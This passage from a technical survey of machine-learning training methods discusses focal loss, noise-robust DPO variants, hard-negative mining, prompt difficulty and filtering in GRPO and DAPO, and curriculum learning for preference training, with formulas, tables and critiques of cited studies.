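On the PASCAL VOC 2007 benchmark, the method raised the accuracy of the smaller of two networks by 2.4 points over hand-designed sampling rules. It also removed the need to fix a ratio of objects to background, because the loss on a neglected class rises until the method selects examples from it.

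Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, kept all the regions and changed the loss instead. If the network gives the recorded label probability p, the focal loss is

−(1 − p)^γ log p

With γ = 0, focal loss is ordinary cross-entropy. At γ = 2, the setting that worked best, the extra factor cuts the loss 100-fold when p is 0.9 but at most fourfold when p is below one half. The detector evaluates about 100,000 locations per image, so without this factor the small losses on easy background add up and outweigh the rest. On the COCO benchmark, focal loss reached an average precision of 36.0, compared with 32.8 for the best version of online hard example mining.

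A robust loss reduces the influence of examples with large errors. Lin and colleagues point out that focal loss does the opposite. This suited their problem, which was too many easy examples rather than too few correct labels.

Like focal loss, DPO already gives more weight to pairs that the model misranks. Its weight on a pair, σ(−z), equals 1 − p, where p = σ(z) is the probability that the model gives to the recorded preference. Using focal loss with γ = 2 would raise the ratio of the weight at z = −3 to the weight at z = 3 from 20 to about 3,600. But preference data lacks the imbalance that justified focal loss in object detection. Both classes are equally common if the order of the responses is random, and every pair starts DPO at z = 0, so training doesn't begin with a large number of easy pairs.

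### Wrong labels among the misranked pairs

Suppose 100 of 1,000 pairs have flipped labels, and the model's mistakes are unrelated to the flips. A model that gets 90% of the true preferences right disagrees with 90 of the 900 correct labels and 90 of the 100 flipped ones, so half of its 180 disagreements are label errors. A model that gets 97% right disagrees with 27 correct labels and 97 flipped ones, so 78% of its 124 disagreements are label errors.

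| True preferences the model gets right | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label errors among disagreements, 10% flipped | 14% | 21% | 31% | 50% | 78% |
| Label errors among disagreements, 30% flipped | 39% | 50% | 63% | 79% | 93% |

Label errors account for most misranked pairs once the model is more accurate than the labels. This holds even if the model's mistakes and the label flips are correlated, because when both are wrong about a pair, they agree, and the pair isn't misranked. Giving misranked pairs more weight therefore teaches a model mostly useful things if it is less accurate than the labels, but mostly errors if it is more accurate.

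The relevant measure is accuracy on the training pairs. It falls if the model memorizes flipped labels, as probably happened with DPO in Liang and colleagues' test on summaries.

The weights make the problem worse. If we assume for simplicity that the model that gets 97% right has margins of only 3 or −3, DPO gives 58% of the total weight to the flipped pairs, which are 10% of the data. It gives 16% to the 27 correctly labeled pairs that the model gets wrong, which are the useful corrections. Focal loss with γ = 2 raises these shares to 78% and 22%, so the pairs that the model ranks as labeled have almost no influence.

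### FocalPO

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *FocalPO*, adapted focal loss to preferences by reversing it. They were responding to a 2024 finding by Chen and colleagues that DPO rarely corrects the pairs a model misranked before training, although it gives them the most weight. Their loss is

−p^γ log p

The factor p^γ shrinks the loss on pairs that the model ranks in the opposite order from the label. An earlier version divided the DPO loss by (1 − p)^γ instead, but its gradients often became undefined during training.

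The new factor has a side effect. Differentiating the loss gives the strength with which it pushes up the margin:

p^γ (1 − p)(1 + γ log p)

The last factor is negative when p is below e^(−1/γ), and training then pushes the model further away from the recorded preference. This threshold is 0.37 at γ = 1, which corresponds to a margin of −0.54, and 0.61 at γ = 2, the usual value for focal loss. DPO starts with p = 0.5 on every pair, so at γ = 2 training would begin by pushing the model away from every recorded preference.

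Liu, Yu and colleagues fixed γ at 0.05, which puts the threshold at e^(−20), about two in a billion, equivalent to a margin of −20. They trained Mistral-7B with β = 0.01, so reaching that margin would require the two log-probability ratios in DPO's formula to differ by 2,000. The sign change almost certainly did not affect their results.

A γ this small also keeps the loss close to DPO's. Liu, Yu and colleagues describe FocalPO as prioritizing pairs that the model already ranks correctly, with the highest weight near a margin of zero. But under the formula, the weight peaks at a margin of about −2.2, and a pair at −3 gets 15 times the weight of one at 3. In the example above, the flipped pairs' share of the weight falls only from 58% to 53%.

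The table gives win rates on two benchmarks of user instructions. SimPO, included for comparison, is a DPO variant that uses no reference model and trains toward a minimum margin between the responses.

| Win rate (%) | DPO | SimPO | FocalPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | 48.2 | 53.7 | 54.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard | 33.1 | 33.8 | 34.6 |
| Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | 20.6 | 21.5 | 22.5 |
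| Mistral-7B, Arena-Hard | 16.4 | 17.0 | 17.1 |

FocalPO beat DPO in all four comparisons, but three of the gains were below two points. The fourth, 6.5 points, is surprisingly large for such a slight change in the weights, so other differences between the training runs may have contributed. Liu, Yu and colleagues also tried the original focal factor, (1 − p)^γ with γ = 1, and it did worse than DPO. The calculation above predicts this if the model is already fairly accurate, but the comparison is uneven because that factor changes the weights far more than FocalPO does. None of these tests used deliberately flipped labels.

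### Dr. DPO and tilted risk

Distributionally robust optimization prepares a model for data that differs from its training set. It considers every dataset within a certain distance of the real one and minimizes the loss on the worst of them, which gives high-loss examples more weight. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, present their method, Dr. DPO, as a way to use this idea against flipped labels. Its loss is

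−β′ log mean[e^(−ℓ(z)/β′)]

where ℓ(z) is the DPO loss on a pair, the mean runs over all pairs, and a smaller β′ makes the method depart further from DPO. Differentiating shows that each pair gets its usual DPO weight multiplied by

e^(−ℓ(z)/β′) / mean[e^(−ℓ(z)/β′)]

This multiplier shrinks as the loss grows, so Dr. DPO gives high-loss pairs less weight, even though it is described as optimizing against the worst case. This happens because Wu and colleagues maximize the log-likelihood, which is minus the loss, over nearby datasets, and so select the most favorable dataset. In their example of two pairs with losses of 0.1 and 1.0, the multipliers at β′ = 1 are 1.42 and 0.58. A worst-case method of equal strength would give 0.58 and 1.42.

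Lowering these weights is sensible when labels are wrong, and an older framework describes it directly. *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2020) replaced the average loss with

(1/t) log mean[e^(tℓ)]

A positive t gives high losses more weight, and a negative t gives them less. *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (2021) notes that t = 0 gives the ordinary average. Dr. DPO is exactly this formula with t = −1/β′. The 2020 paper also proved that the tilted loss never falls as t rises, so Dr. DPO's loss is never above the average loss, whereas a worst-case loss is never below it. Wu and colleagues cite neither paper and derive their formula from distributionally robust optimization, so they appear to have rediscovered negative tilting independently.

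At its default setting of β′ = 1, Dr. DPO is also closely connected to symmetric losses. In this case e^(−ℓ(z)) equals p, so minimizing the loss over a whole dataset means maximizing the average p, which is the same as minimizing the sigmoid loss that SymPO uses. With unlimited data, Dr. DPO at this setting therefore has the same protection as SymPO against uniform flips at any rate below one half, although Wu and colleagues don't derive this. In small batches the match is only approximate, because the formula divides by each batch's own mean.

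In the example with margins of 3 and −3, this setting gives every pair the same weight. The flipped pairs' share falls from 58% to 10%, but the useful corrections' share also falls, from 16% to 3%.

Wu and colleagues tested the method by training Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's dialogue data with some preference labels flipped at random. The table shows how often the trained models' rankings of test pairs matched the labels.

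| Accuracy (%), by share of labels flipped | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.6 | 62.3 | 61.3 | 58.5 | 55.2 |
| Robust DPO | 64.4 | 62.7 | 62.5 | 60.6 | 57.1 |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2 | 65.4 | 64.2 | 62.7 | 58.8 |

Dr. DPO led at every noise level, and most of its lead over DPO existed before any labels were flipped. Wu and colleagues attribute that initial lead to errors already in the dataset. The win rates are harder to believe, because Dr. DPO's rose from 56.7% to 61.7% when 40% of labels were flipped, while DPO's fell from 54.4% to 49.0%. Random label errors should not improve a model's answers, so these win rates are probably uncertain by several points.

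Methods that do guard against a worst case have a different purpose. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) addresses models that are trained on one population's preferences and then used by people with different ones. Here, a high-loss pair may record the view of an underrepresented group, so giving it less weight would be a mistake. *DPO-PRO* criticizes such methods as too conservative and instead penalizes the model for overconfidence where the preference signal is weak.

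Winsorized DPO limits the influence of extreme pairs more directly. Winsorizing, an old statistical technique, pulls extreme values back to a cutoff instead of discarding them. According to *PORT* (2026), winsorized DPO applies this kind of reweighting to whole preference pairs. *CompassDPO* (2026) uses the model's margins to steer training and argues that earlier robust methods largely overlook how unreliable pairs distort the update from an entire batch.

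### Difficult examples in DPO

A pair can have a high loss even though its label is correct. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, argue that some correctly labeled pairs are too difficult for a given model and that training on them does harm.

They measured difficulty on pairs outside each model's training data, so that a memorized label could not make a pair look easy. They split the dataset in half, trained a model on each half with DPO, computed its loss on the other half, and averaged the results over three random splits. Difficulty in this sense is fairly stable. In 40 runs, with four models each trained on ten subsets, the models learned to rank 300 test pairs in much the same order.

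Gao, Li and colleagues then trained four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and on a smaller, cleaner dataset from Argilla. Training on only the easiest 50% or 60% of pairs worked better than training on all of them, and shuffling the easy pairs worked about as well as sorting them. Their method, Selective DPO, keeps the easiest half of UltraFeedback. It raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 15.1% to 27.1% with Mistral-7B and from 18.2% to 24.9% with Llama-3-8B. The unadjusted win rates rose even more, partly because the method favors longer responses.

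They offer three pieces of evidence that wrong labels are not the main cause. Flipping the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs did not prevent the harm. Flipping only the labels that a separate reward model judged wrong raised the adjusted win rates by less than one point. Larger models also benefited from harder pairs. The best share of the Argilla data to keep was 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model and 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one.

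The test that flipped the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs is weak evidence. Suppose 10% of all labels are wrong and all of them are in that 40%. Three quarters of the flipped labels were correct before the flip, so flipping raises the overall error rate from 10% to 30%. The test shows that most of the difficult pairs have correct labels, but the wrong ones could still cause much of the harm.

Label errors alone could also produce an effect of model size like the one Gao, Li and colleagues found. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes of its own, so it needs to drop fewer correctly labeled pairs to remove the mislabeled ones. With 10% of labels flipped, a hypothetical model that gets 70% of true preferences right agrees with 66% of the labels, and one that gets 90% right agrees with 82%. The selective flipping is better evidence for their view, provided the reward model that chose the labels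 was reliable.

The main cause may differ between datasets. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) used a robust loss to detect wrong labels in Anthropic's dialogue data, and removing them improved several alignment methods. This is consistent with Pan and colleagues' finding that Cleanlab flagged a far larger share of that dataset than of UltraFeedback.

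### Telling wrong labels from hard pairs

A pair can have a high loss because its label is wrong, because it is too difficult for the model, or because the model has yet to learn from it. Developers should drop, flip or discount a wrong label. They should leave out a pair that is too difficult or save it for a stronger model, and keep a pair the model can still learn from.

The current loss can't distinguish these cases, but other measurements can help. If the model can learn from a pair, the loss on similar unseen pairs should fall as training continues. If the pair is too difficult, its loss should stay high for this model but fall for a larger one. If the pair is mislabeled, its loss should stay high even for a much stronger model, and new annotators should usually choose the other response. These tests are imperfect, since a larger model can share a smaller one's biases, and they take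 more work than reading off a loss.

New annotations are particularly valuable for close pairs. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, calculated how well anyone could detect a flip from a single label. Even with perfect knowledge of people's preferences, and with flipped and correct labels equally likely beforehand, the chance of a wrong verdict is at least

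1 / (1 + e^|d|)

where d is the true margin between the responses. This is 5% at a margin of 3, 27% at a margin of 1 and 50% for a tie. No weighting rule can recover information that the label doesn't contain.

Their own method, RW-DPO, therefore acts only on pairs whose labels clearly contradict the model's ranking. It starts with an ordinary DPO fit, keeps the full weight of pairs with little or no contradiction, reduces the weight of stronger contradictions, and can reverse the most extreme ones. Because margins grow during training, a fixed cutoff would flag more and more pairs, so RW-DPO first divides the margins by a measure of their spread.

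RW-DPO's win rate did not fall as the share of flipped labels rose from 10% to 30%, and it beat DPO trained on clean labels. But RW-DPO relies on the model's confidence to assess labels, so it can also reverse a correct label if the model is confidently wrong about a difficult pair.

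## Choosing hard negatives and hard prompts

Reweighting and filtering start from a fixed dataset. Developers who generate their own training data also choose which worse response to pair with a good one and which prompts to train on. Researchers in face recognition and search had faced the first choice earlier, and reinforcement learning researchers had faced a version of the second.

### Hard and semi-hard negatives

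Metric learning trains a network to turn each input into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar inputs end up close together. Search systems use the same idea when a retriever embeds a query and a large collection of passages, then returns the passages closest to the query. Training requires negatives, which are inputs that should end up far apart. Most randomly chosen negatives soon become too easy for the network to learn anything from them.

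Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, trained a face-recognition network on triplets: an anchor photo, a positive (another photo of the same person) and a negative (a photo of someone else). If d is the squared distance between two embeddings, the loss is

max(0, d(anchor, positive) − d(anchor, negative) + 0.2)

A triplet contributes nothing to training once the negative is at least 0.2 farther from the anchor than the positive is. Picking the negative closest to the anchor helps avoid such triplets, but Schroff and colleagues saw two problems with it. If the search covered the whole training set, mislabeled and badly photographed faces would dominate the hardest examples. Early in training, the hardest negatives could also make the network collapse, giving every face the same embedding.

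Training can collapse the embeddings because this sometimes lowers the loss. When the negative is closer to the anchor than the positive is, the loss is above 0.2. If all embeddings are identical, both distances are zero and the loss is exactly 0.2.

FaceNet therefore used semi-hard negatives, which are farther from the anchor than the positive is, but by less than 0.2. The loss on these examples is already below 0.2, so collapsing would raise it. Schroff and colleagues searched for them within batches of about 1,800 images. *Deep Metric Learning via Facility Location* (2016) notes that batches of this size strain GPU memory.

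Search also suffers from false negatives, because annotators usually mark only a few relevant passages per query and training treats all others as irrelevant. If a collection of a million passages contains ten that are relevant to a query and annotators marked one, a random negative is actually relevant about once in 100,000 draws. But if the retriever's top 20 contains the marked passage and five unmarked relevant ones, 5 of the other 19, or 26%, are false negatives. A better retriever raises this share, just as label errors make up a larger share of the pairs that a more accurate preference model misranks.

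### Language models as retrievers

Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization*, applied these ideas to preference training through an explicit analogy:

| Search | Language model |
|---|---|
| Query | Prompt |
| Collection of passages | All possible responses |
| Retriever, which finds candidates quickly | Language model |
| Reranker, a slower model that reads query and passage together | Reward model |
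| Chance that the top N passages include a relevant one | Chance that N responses include a correct one |

In this view, preference training teaches the retriever to reproduce the reranker's judgments. The analogy also helps explain why the choice of negatives matters in preference training but not in ordinary next-word training. A search engine cannot compare a query with every passage at each training step, so it needs a sample of negatives. Preference training needs one too, because a language model cannot list every possible response. Next-word training does not, because the model can compare the right token with its whole vocabulary.

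Jin and colleagues tested four kinds of negatives by training Mathstral-7B with three rounds of DPO on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The preferred response was always correct. From easiest to hardest, the rejected response was:

- a response to an unrelated prompt from another dataset
- a response to a different GSM8K problem
- a wrong answer to the same problem, sampled at temperature 1
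- a wrong answer to the same problem, sampled at temperature 0.7

Temperature controls how random the sampling is. At a low temperature, a model mostly produces its most probable responses, so its wrong answers are the mistakes it is most likely to make. Accuracy on test problems rose with each increase in hardness, as the retrieval research predicted. But GSM8K has known answers, so this test largely avoids false negatives.

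General instructions have no answer key, so Jin and colleagues used a reward model to choose the better response, and they varied the temperature. Lowering the temperature improved performance until it reached about 1 for Mistral-7B and 0.9 for the smaller Gemma-2-2B. Below that, performance fell because the responses became too similar. Labels on nearly tied responses are close to random, so this is another form of the false-negative problem.

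Their full method, LARPO, guards against it. One version samples ten responses and uses the one with the highest reward as the positive and the three with the lowest as negatives. The negatives are hard because the model wrote them itself, but the gap in reward makes it unlikely that they are as good as the positive. Jin and colleagues cite the search literature when they introduce hard negatives, so the idea is openly borrowed from that field.

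GRPO needs no separate search for hard negatives, because it samples wrong answers in proportion to their probability under the model, but a few of them can still dominate training. In *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) show that the push to lower a wrong answer's probability can grow without limit as that probability rises above its value at sampling. They cap the push and reduce it for answers that are already improbable under the model, citing focal loss and hard-negative mining as precedents.

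### When a group of answers teaches nothing

In GRPO, the main choice left to the developer is the prompt. If the model solves a prompt with probability p and rewards are 1 or 0, the variance of the reward is p(1 − p), and the chance that all G answers in a group agree, so that the group produces no update, is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

| Success rate p | 1% | 5% | 25% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
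| Reward variance | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Chance that all 8 answers agree | 92% | 66% | 10% | 0.8% | 43% |
| Chance that all 16 answers agree | 85% | 44% | 1% | 0.003% | 19% |

Under the formula, a prompt solved 10% of the time is as informative as one solved 90% of the time. But as the model improves during training, the easier prompt soon reaches 100% and stops contributing, while the harder one passes through the most informative range before it gets there.

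### Older rules for learnable examples

*Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) addressed a similar choice for reinforcement learning agents that store past steps and train on them again. Ideally, an agent would replay the steps it would learn most from, but it cannot measure this directly. The method instead uses the temporal-difference error, which is the gap between the value the agent predicted and the sum of the reward it then received and its next prediction. The chance of replaying a step is proportional to the size of this error raised to a power between 0 and 1, where 0 makes every step equally likely. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same formula to language models.

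A large error can be misleading. A step with a random reward, for instance, remains surprising however often the agent replays it. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, found the same problem in classification, where the examples with the highest loss were overwhelmingly mislabeled. Others were outliers, unlikely to matter at test time. Their method, RHO-LOSS, chooses the examples with the highest

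current loss − loss of a second model trained only on held-out data

The second term estimates the loss that would remain after learning from other data. An example the model has already learned might score 0.1 − 0.1 = 0, a mislabeled one 4 − 4 = 0, and a learnable one 2 − 0.3 = 1.7. The second model can be small and fairly inaccurate. On Clothing-1M, a million web images with noisy labels, RHO-LOSS matched the accuracy of random selection in one eighteenth of the steps, and its final accuracy was two points higher. *Prioritizing Samples in Reinforcement Learning with Reducible Loss* (2022) used the same idea to choose which steps an agent replays.

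Selecting prompts by reward variance is a similar rule that takes less compute. It excludes prompts the model always solves and those it never solves. Variance that remains after an agent has learned p is noise in the older work, where the agent only predicts rewards, but it is useful in GRPO because the model's own answers caused the different rewards and training can make the successful answers more likely. Unlike RHO-LOSS, however, reward variance doesn't estimate how much the model would improve.

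### DAPO's dynamic sampling

*DAPO* (2025) introduced dynamic sampling. The model writes 16 answers to each prompt, and the filter discards prompts whose answers are all right or all wrong. Sampling continues until the batch is full. Without the filter, the model fully solved more and more prompts during training, which left fewer useful ones in each batch and made the updates noisier.

Dynamic sampling was the last of several changes the developers made to GRPO when training Qwen2.5-32B. It raised the score on AIME 2024, a difficult high-school math contest, from 42% to 50%, the largest gain of any single change, but it might have helped less without the earlier ones.

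The filter improves the batch but does not make hard prompts easier to learn from. When the model solves a prompt 5% of the time, the filter discards 44% of that prompt's groups. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticizes the filter for concentrating training on prompts of medium difficulty, and instead gives harder prompts more attempts. A prompt solved half the time needs 5 answers for a 90% chance of getting both right and wrong ones, while a prompt solved 5% of the time needs 45.

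An experiment in *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) supports spending the extra attempts on hard prompts. It compared groups of 4, 8 and 16 answers on easy, medium and hard training sets. Larger groups increased the share of test problems that the model solved at least once in 256 attempts when the training prompts were hard, but reduced it when they were easy.

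Another criticism of dynamic sampling is less convincing. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) proves that on hard prompts the filter greatly increases the average penalty for a wrong answer but barely changes the average bonus for a correct one. With 16 answers per prompt and a 1% success rate, the penalty grows about sevenfold. The average grows because the filter removes groups that contain only wrong answers, whose advantages are all zero. In the remaining groups, bonuses and penalties still cancel exactly, as they would without the filter.

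*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that accuracy peaked around step 75 and that dynamic sampling then held back further improvement. The paper suggests that the filter can remove all the correct answers and leave the wrong ones, but this doesn't fit DAPO's rule, which keeps or discards whole groups of answers.

### Training on the hardest tenth

Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, asked which prompts to choose when a developer can afford only 10% of the available data. They measured difficulty before training by having each model attempt every GSM8K problem five times. For a second task, tracking seven objects through a series of swaps, they used ten attempts. In separate runs, they then trained on the 10% of problems with the lowest success rates, the 10% with the highest, the 10% nearest the median and a random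 10%. Every run used GRPO with groups of eight for 1,000 steps.

| Gain in test accuracy (points) | Easy | Medium | Random | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 34.9 | 39.4 |
| GSM8K, Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 36.2 | 37.3 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 | 39.4 | 39.4 | 40.3 |
| Shuffled objects, Qwen3-4B | 0.8 | −3.2 | −1.6 | 13.6 |
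| Shuffled objects, Qwen3-14B | 3.2 | 10.1 | 12.5 | 22.4 |
| Shuffled objects, Phi-4 | 29.6 | 28.8 | 28.8 | 32.8 |

Pikus and colleagues summarize these results as gains of up to 47% from the hardest examples and 3–15% from easy ones. The range for easy examples matches the first three rows, but the largest gain in their tables is 40.3 points.

Hard prompts gave the best results in every comparison. On GSM8K, however, hard prompts beat random ones by only one to five points, so most of the benefit came from avoiding easy prompts. The gaps on the shuffled objects task are larger but less reliable, because a tenth of that training set is only 12 problems.

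Their explanation is that hard prompts produce mixed groups for longer. On GSM8K, excluding Llama, 30–40% of the updates on hard prompts had mixed rewards, compared with 4–8% on easy ones. Across all models and training sets, the share of updates with mixed rewards accounted for about two thirds of the variation in gains. Llama also fits the pattern. It started out weaker, so even easy prompts gave mixed groups 21% of the time, and the choice of prompts mattered much less.

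These figures also show that, for the first three models, most "medium" GSM8K prompts either started far from a 50% success rate or soon moved away from it. A prompt that a model solves half the time gives a mixed group of eight more than 99% of the time, but only 19–25% of updates on these prompts were mixed. The experiment therefore does not show that training on hard prompts works better than training on prompts that stay at medium difficulty.

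The label "hard" was also imprecise. A model that solves a problem 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing it five times in a row, so the hardest tenth probably included many problems the model could sometimes solve.

Pikus and colleagues also report that Qwen3-4B improved on AIME 2025 only when it was trained on hard prompts. The improvement, from 33% to 40%, amounts to one more correct answer on a 15-question test.

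### Contrary results from 2026

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In its experiments with two Qwen2.5-Math models, medium problems gave the largest gains and hard ones the smallest. Training on easy and medium problems together also beat training on the full dataset.

Much of the conflict comes from the definition of "hard", which here meant that the model gave no correct answer in eight attempts. Adding problems that a model solved only occasionally almost always helped. Both studies are therefore consistent with preferring difficult but solvable problems.

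The 2026 experiments also trained models on one problem at a time. Some hard problems improved performance on other problems, but many reduced it, sometimes below the starting level. In one harmful case, the model got its reward by writing the correct answer to a geometry problem without any reasoning. Lucky answers like this make up a larger share of the rewards on hard prompts. If 2% of failed attempts still end in the right answer, lucky answers make up about 2% of the rewards on a prompt the model really solves half the time, but about half of the rewards on a prompt it really solves 2% of the time.

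Yadav, Yadav and Goyal (2026), in *Limits of Difficulty Scaling*, used human difficulty ratings instead. They trained small Qwen2.5 models on problems from MATH, a dataset with five difficulty levels. Dropping levels 4 and 5 raised accuracy from 18.7% to 21.5% for the 0.5-billion-parameter model and from 36.6% to 38.4% for the 1.5-billion one, but made no difference for the 3-billion one. The 1.5-billion model also did better on level 5 problems when it had not trained on them (14.9% against 12.5%). Training on a random subset the same size as the easier one gave worse results than training on the full data, so the gain did not come from using less data. Level 5 problems may be too hard for models this small, whereas Pikus and colleagues trained larger models on easier problems.

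### When medium difficulty should win

A simplified calculation shows that the length of training matters too. It treats each prompt as a choice between one right and one wrong answer, with one adjustable number setting the odds. If training follows the exact gradient of the expected reward, the success rate p grows at a rate proportional to [p(1 − p)]². The table gives the gains for a short run and for one six times as long.

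| Starting success rate | 5% | 25% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain after a short run (points) | 1 | 26 | 25 | 3 |
| Gain after a run six times as long (points) | 71 | 70 | 46 | 7 |

Medium prompts improve more when training is short, and hard prompts improve more when it is long. GRPO's division by the standard deviation speeds up improvement on hard prompts relative to medium ones, but hard prompts still improve more slowly at first. In this model, a prompt with a success rate of zero never improves. This roughly matches results from training on hardware code in *How LLMs Fail and Generalize in RTL Coding for Hardware Design?* (2026), where the largest gains came on test problems that the language model had solved less than 20% of the time, but 10 of the 156 problems stayed unsolved.

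The calculation ignores how training on one prompt affects performance on others, which can be a reason to avoid hard prompts. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* that training on hard problems did most to widen the range of problems a model could solve, but that long training on them made it forget easier ones. They reproduced this with a digit classifier that had seen some digits far more often than others. GRPO training on the rare digits helped at first, then lowered overall performance as the network forgot the common ones. A developer who wants reliable answers to ordinary questions therefore has reason to keep some easier prompts in training.

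Prompts somewhat harder than medium may often work best. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (Li, Chen and Lu, 2026) reports a GSM8K experiment that remeasured difficulty as the model improved. Staying with medium prompts gave 64.5% accuracy, moving on to moderately harder ones gave 65.9%, and moving to even harder ones gave 64.1%.

Such fine distinctions require more accurate measurements of difficulty than a handful of attempts can provide. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) repeatedly classified 1,023 MATH problems as hard if a small model solved them at most 10% of the time. With 8 to 16 attempts per problem, two sets of hard problems from the same model shared only 63–73% of the problems that appeared in either. They estimate that 90% agreement would take 242 attempts per problem. The model also solved 116 of 218 problems at least once in 128 later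 attempts, although these problems had been excluded because some training run had never earned a reward on them.

Difficulty also depends on the model and its response limit. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) sorted 15,470 problems by whether a model solved them never, sometimes or always, and 32% fell into different categories for GPT-5-nano and gpt-oss-120b. Raising the response limit for gpt-oss-120b from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens cut the share of hard problems from 33% to 11%, which means that many had been hard only because the model ran out of tokens.

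## Ordering training from easy to hard

Difficulty can also determine when a model sees an example. Curriculum learning and self-paced learning both start with easy examples and add harder ones later. In experiments on image classifiers, this order helped little unless training was short or the labels were noisy. Post-training often has both short runs and noisy labels, so ordering might help there.

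### How a curriculum works

A curriculum combines a difficulty score with a pacing rule. The score ranks the examples, and the pacing rule sets how many of them the model can train on at each point. For example, training might begin with the easiest 20% of the data and add the rest gradually over the first half of the run.

Self-paced learning replaces the fixed ranking with the model's current losses. Leaving out a regularization term, it minimizes

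Σ vᵢℓᵢ − λ Σ vᵢ

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i, and vᵢ is 1 if training includes the example and 0 if it doesn't. Including an example adds its loss to the total and subtracts λ, so the best choice for a given model is to include every example with a loss below λ. Training alternates between choosing examples and updating the model, while λ rises until all the data is included.

Self-paced learning with a fixed loss threshold λ is small-loss selection. Raising λ during training turns this filter into a curriculum, because the high-loss examples come back later. Both methods need a warm-up in DPO because all the losses start out equal.

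### Thousands of orderings on image data

In *When Do Curricula Work?*, Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020) trained more than 25,000 image classifiers to find out when ordering helps. They scored each image's difficulty using networks that had not trained on it. They then tried 180 pacing rules with the images in three orders: easy to hard, hard to easy and random. The training set grows over time even with random order, so the comparison separates the effect of the order from the effect of starting with less data.

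In runs of about 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the order of the examples made no difference. The best average result on CIFAR-10 came from a random order. Many curricula beat the average ordinary run, but the best of 180 curricula would probably do so by luck. For a fairer comparison, Wu and colleagues divided 540 ordinary runs into 180 groups of three and took the group with the highest average. No curriculum did significantly better than that group.

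Easy-to-hard order helped on CIFAR-100 when training was cut to the equivalent of five epochs or one. In the shortest runs, gradually adding examples in random order also beat ordinary training, so part of the gain came from growing the training set rather than from the order.

Easy-to-hard order also clearly performed best when 20% to 80% of the labels were randomized. But at 20% and 60% noise, the best pacing rules left out the images with randomized labels for the whole run. At 40% noise, none of the tested rules kept the matching 60% of the data. At least part of the gain with noisy labels therefore came from filtering rather than order.

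### A curriculum for preference pairs

Pattnaik, Maheshwary and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Alignment using Curriculum Learning & Ranked Preferences*, applied the idea to DPO. They took 5,000 UltraFeedback prompts, each with four responses that GPT-4 had rated. Their method, Curri-DPO, trains in three rounds:

1. the best response against the worst
2. the best response against the third best
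3. the best response against the second best

A wide gap in ratings counts as easy. After each round, the newly trained model becomes the reference model for the next.

The table compares Curri-DPO with versions that lack some of its parts. MT-Bench scores run from 1 to 10, and the other columns give win rates (%) against the model before DPO.

| Zephyr-7B | MT-Bench | Vicuna | WizardLM | UltraFeedback |
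|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best against worst only | 7.08 | 93.2 | 83.4 | 82.9 |
| All three pairs, shuffled | 6.91 | 84.3 | 74.7 | 79.3 |
| Easy to hard, one run | 7.04 | 74.6 | 73.1 | 77.5 |
| Easy to hard, three rounds, fixed reference | 6.94 | 85.0 | 81.6 | 83.2 |
| Easy to hard, three rounds, updated reference | 7.43 | 90.7 | 87.1 | 87.9 |

The full method beat shuffled training on every test, but the order of the pairs explains only part of the gain. Sorting the pairs from easy to hard within a single run gave lower win rates than shuffling them. Splitting the same order into three rounds raised win rates by 6 to 10 points over the single sorted run, presumably because of details other than order, such as restarting the learning-rate schedule. Updating the reference model added about five more points.

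Updating the reference model could help even without a curriculum, because it can act like lowering β. In DPO's exact solution, each round multiplies the reference model's probabilities by e^(r/β) and rescales them to sum to one. If three rounds learn the same reward r, and each uses the previous round's model as its reference, the combined factor is e^(3r/β), the same as a single round with β/3. Training on shuffled pairs with an updated reference would show how much of the gain comes from this effect, but Pattnaik and colleagues did not include that run.

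Their best evidence for order comes from a 13-billion-parameter model, which they trained both from easy to hard and from hard to easy. Easy to hard had a win rate of 69.4% on UltraFeedback and 76.1% on WizardLM, compared with 66.1% and 70.6% for hard to easy. The WizardLM gap is about 12 of 218 prompts.

Difficulty and label noise are also hard to separate in this curriculum. Label errors are more common when the two responses are similar, so the last round probably has the most errors. *Curriculum Direct Preference Optimization for Diffusion and Consistency Models* (2024) has the same confound because it trains image generators first on pairs that are far apart in a reward model's ranking, then on closer ones.

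### Adaptive curricula for verifiable rewards

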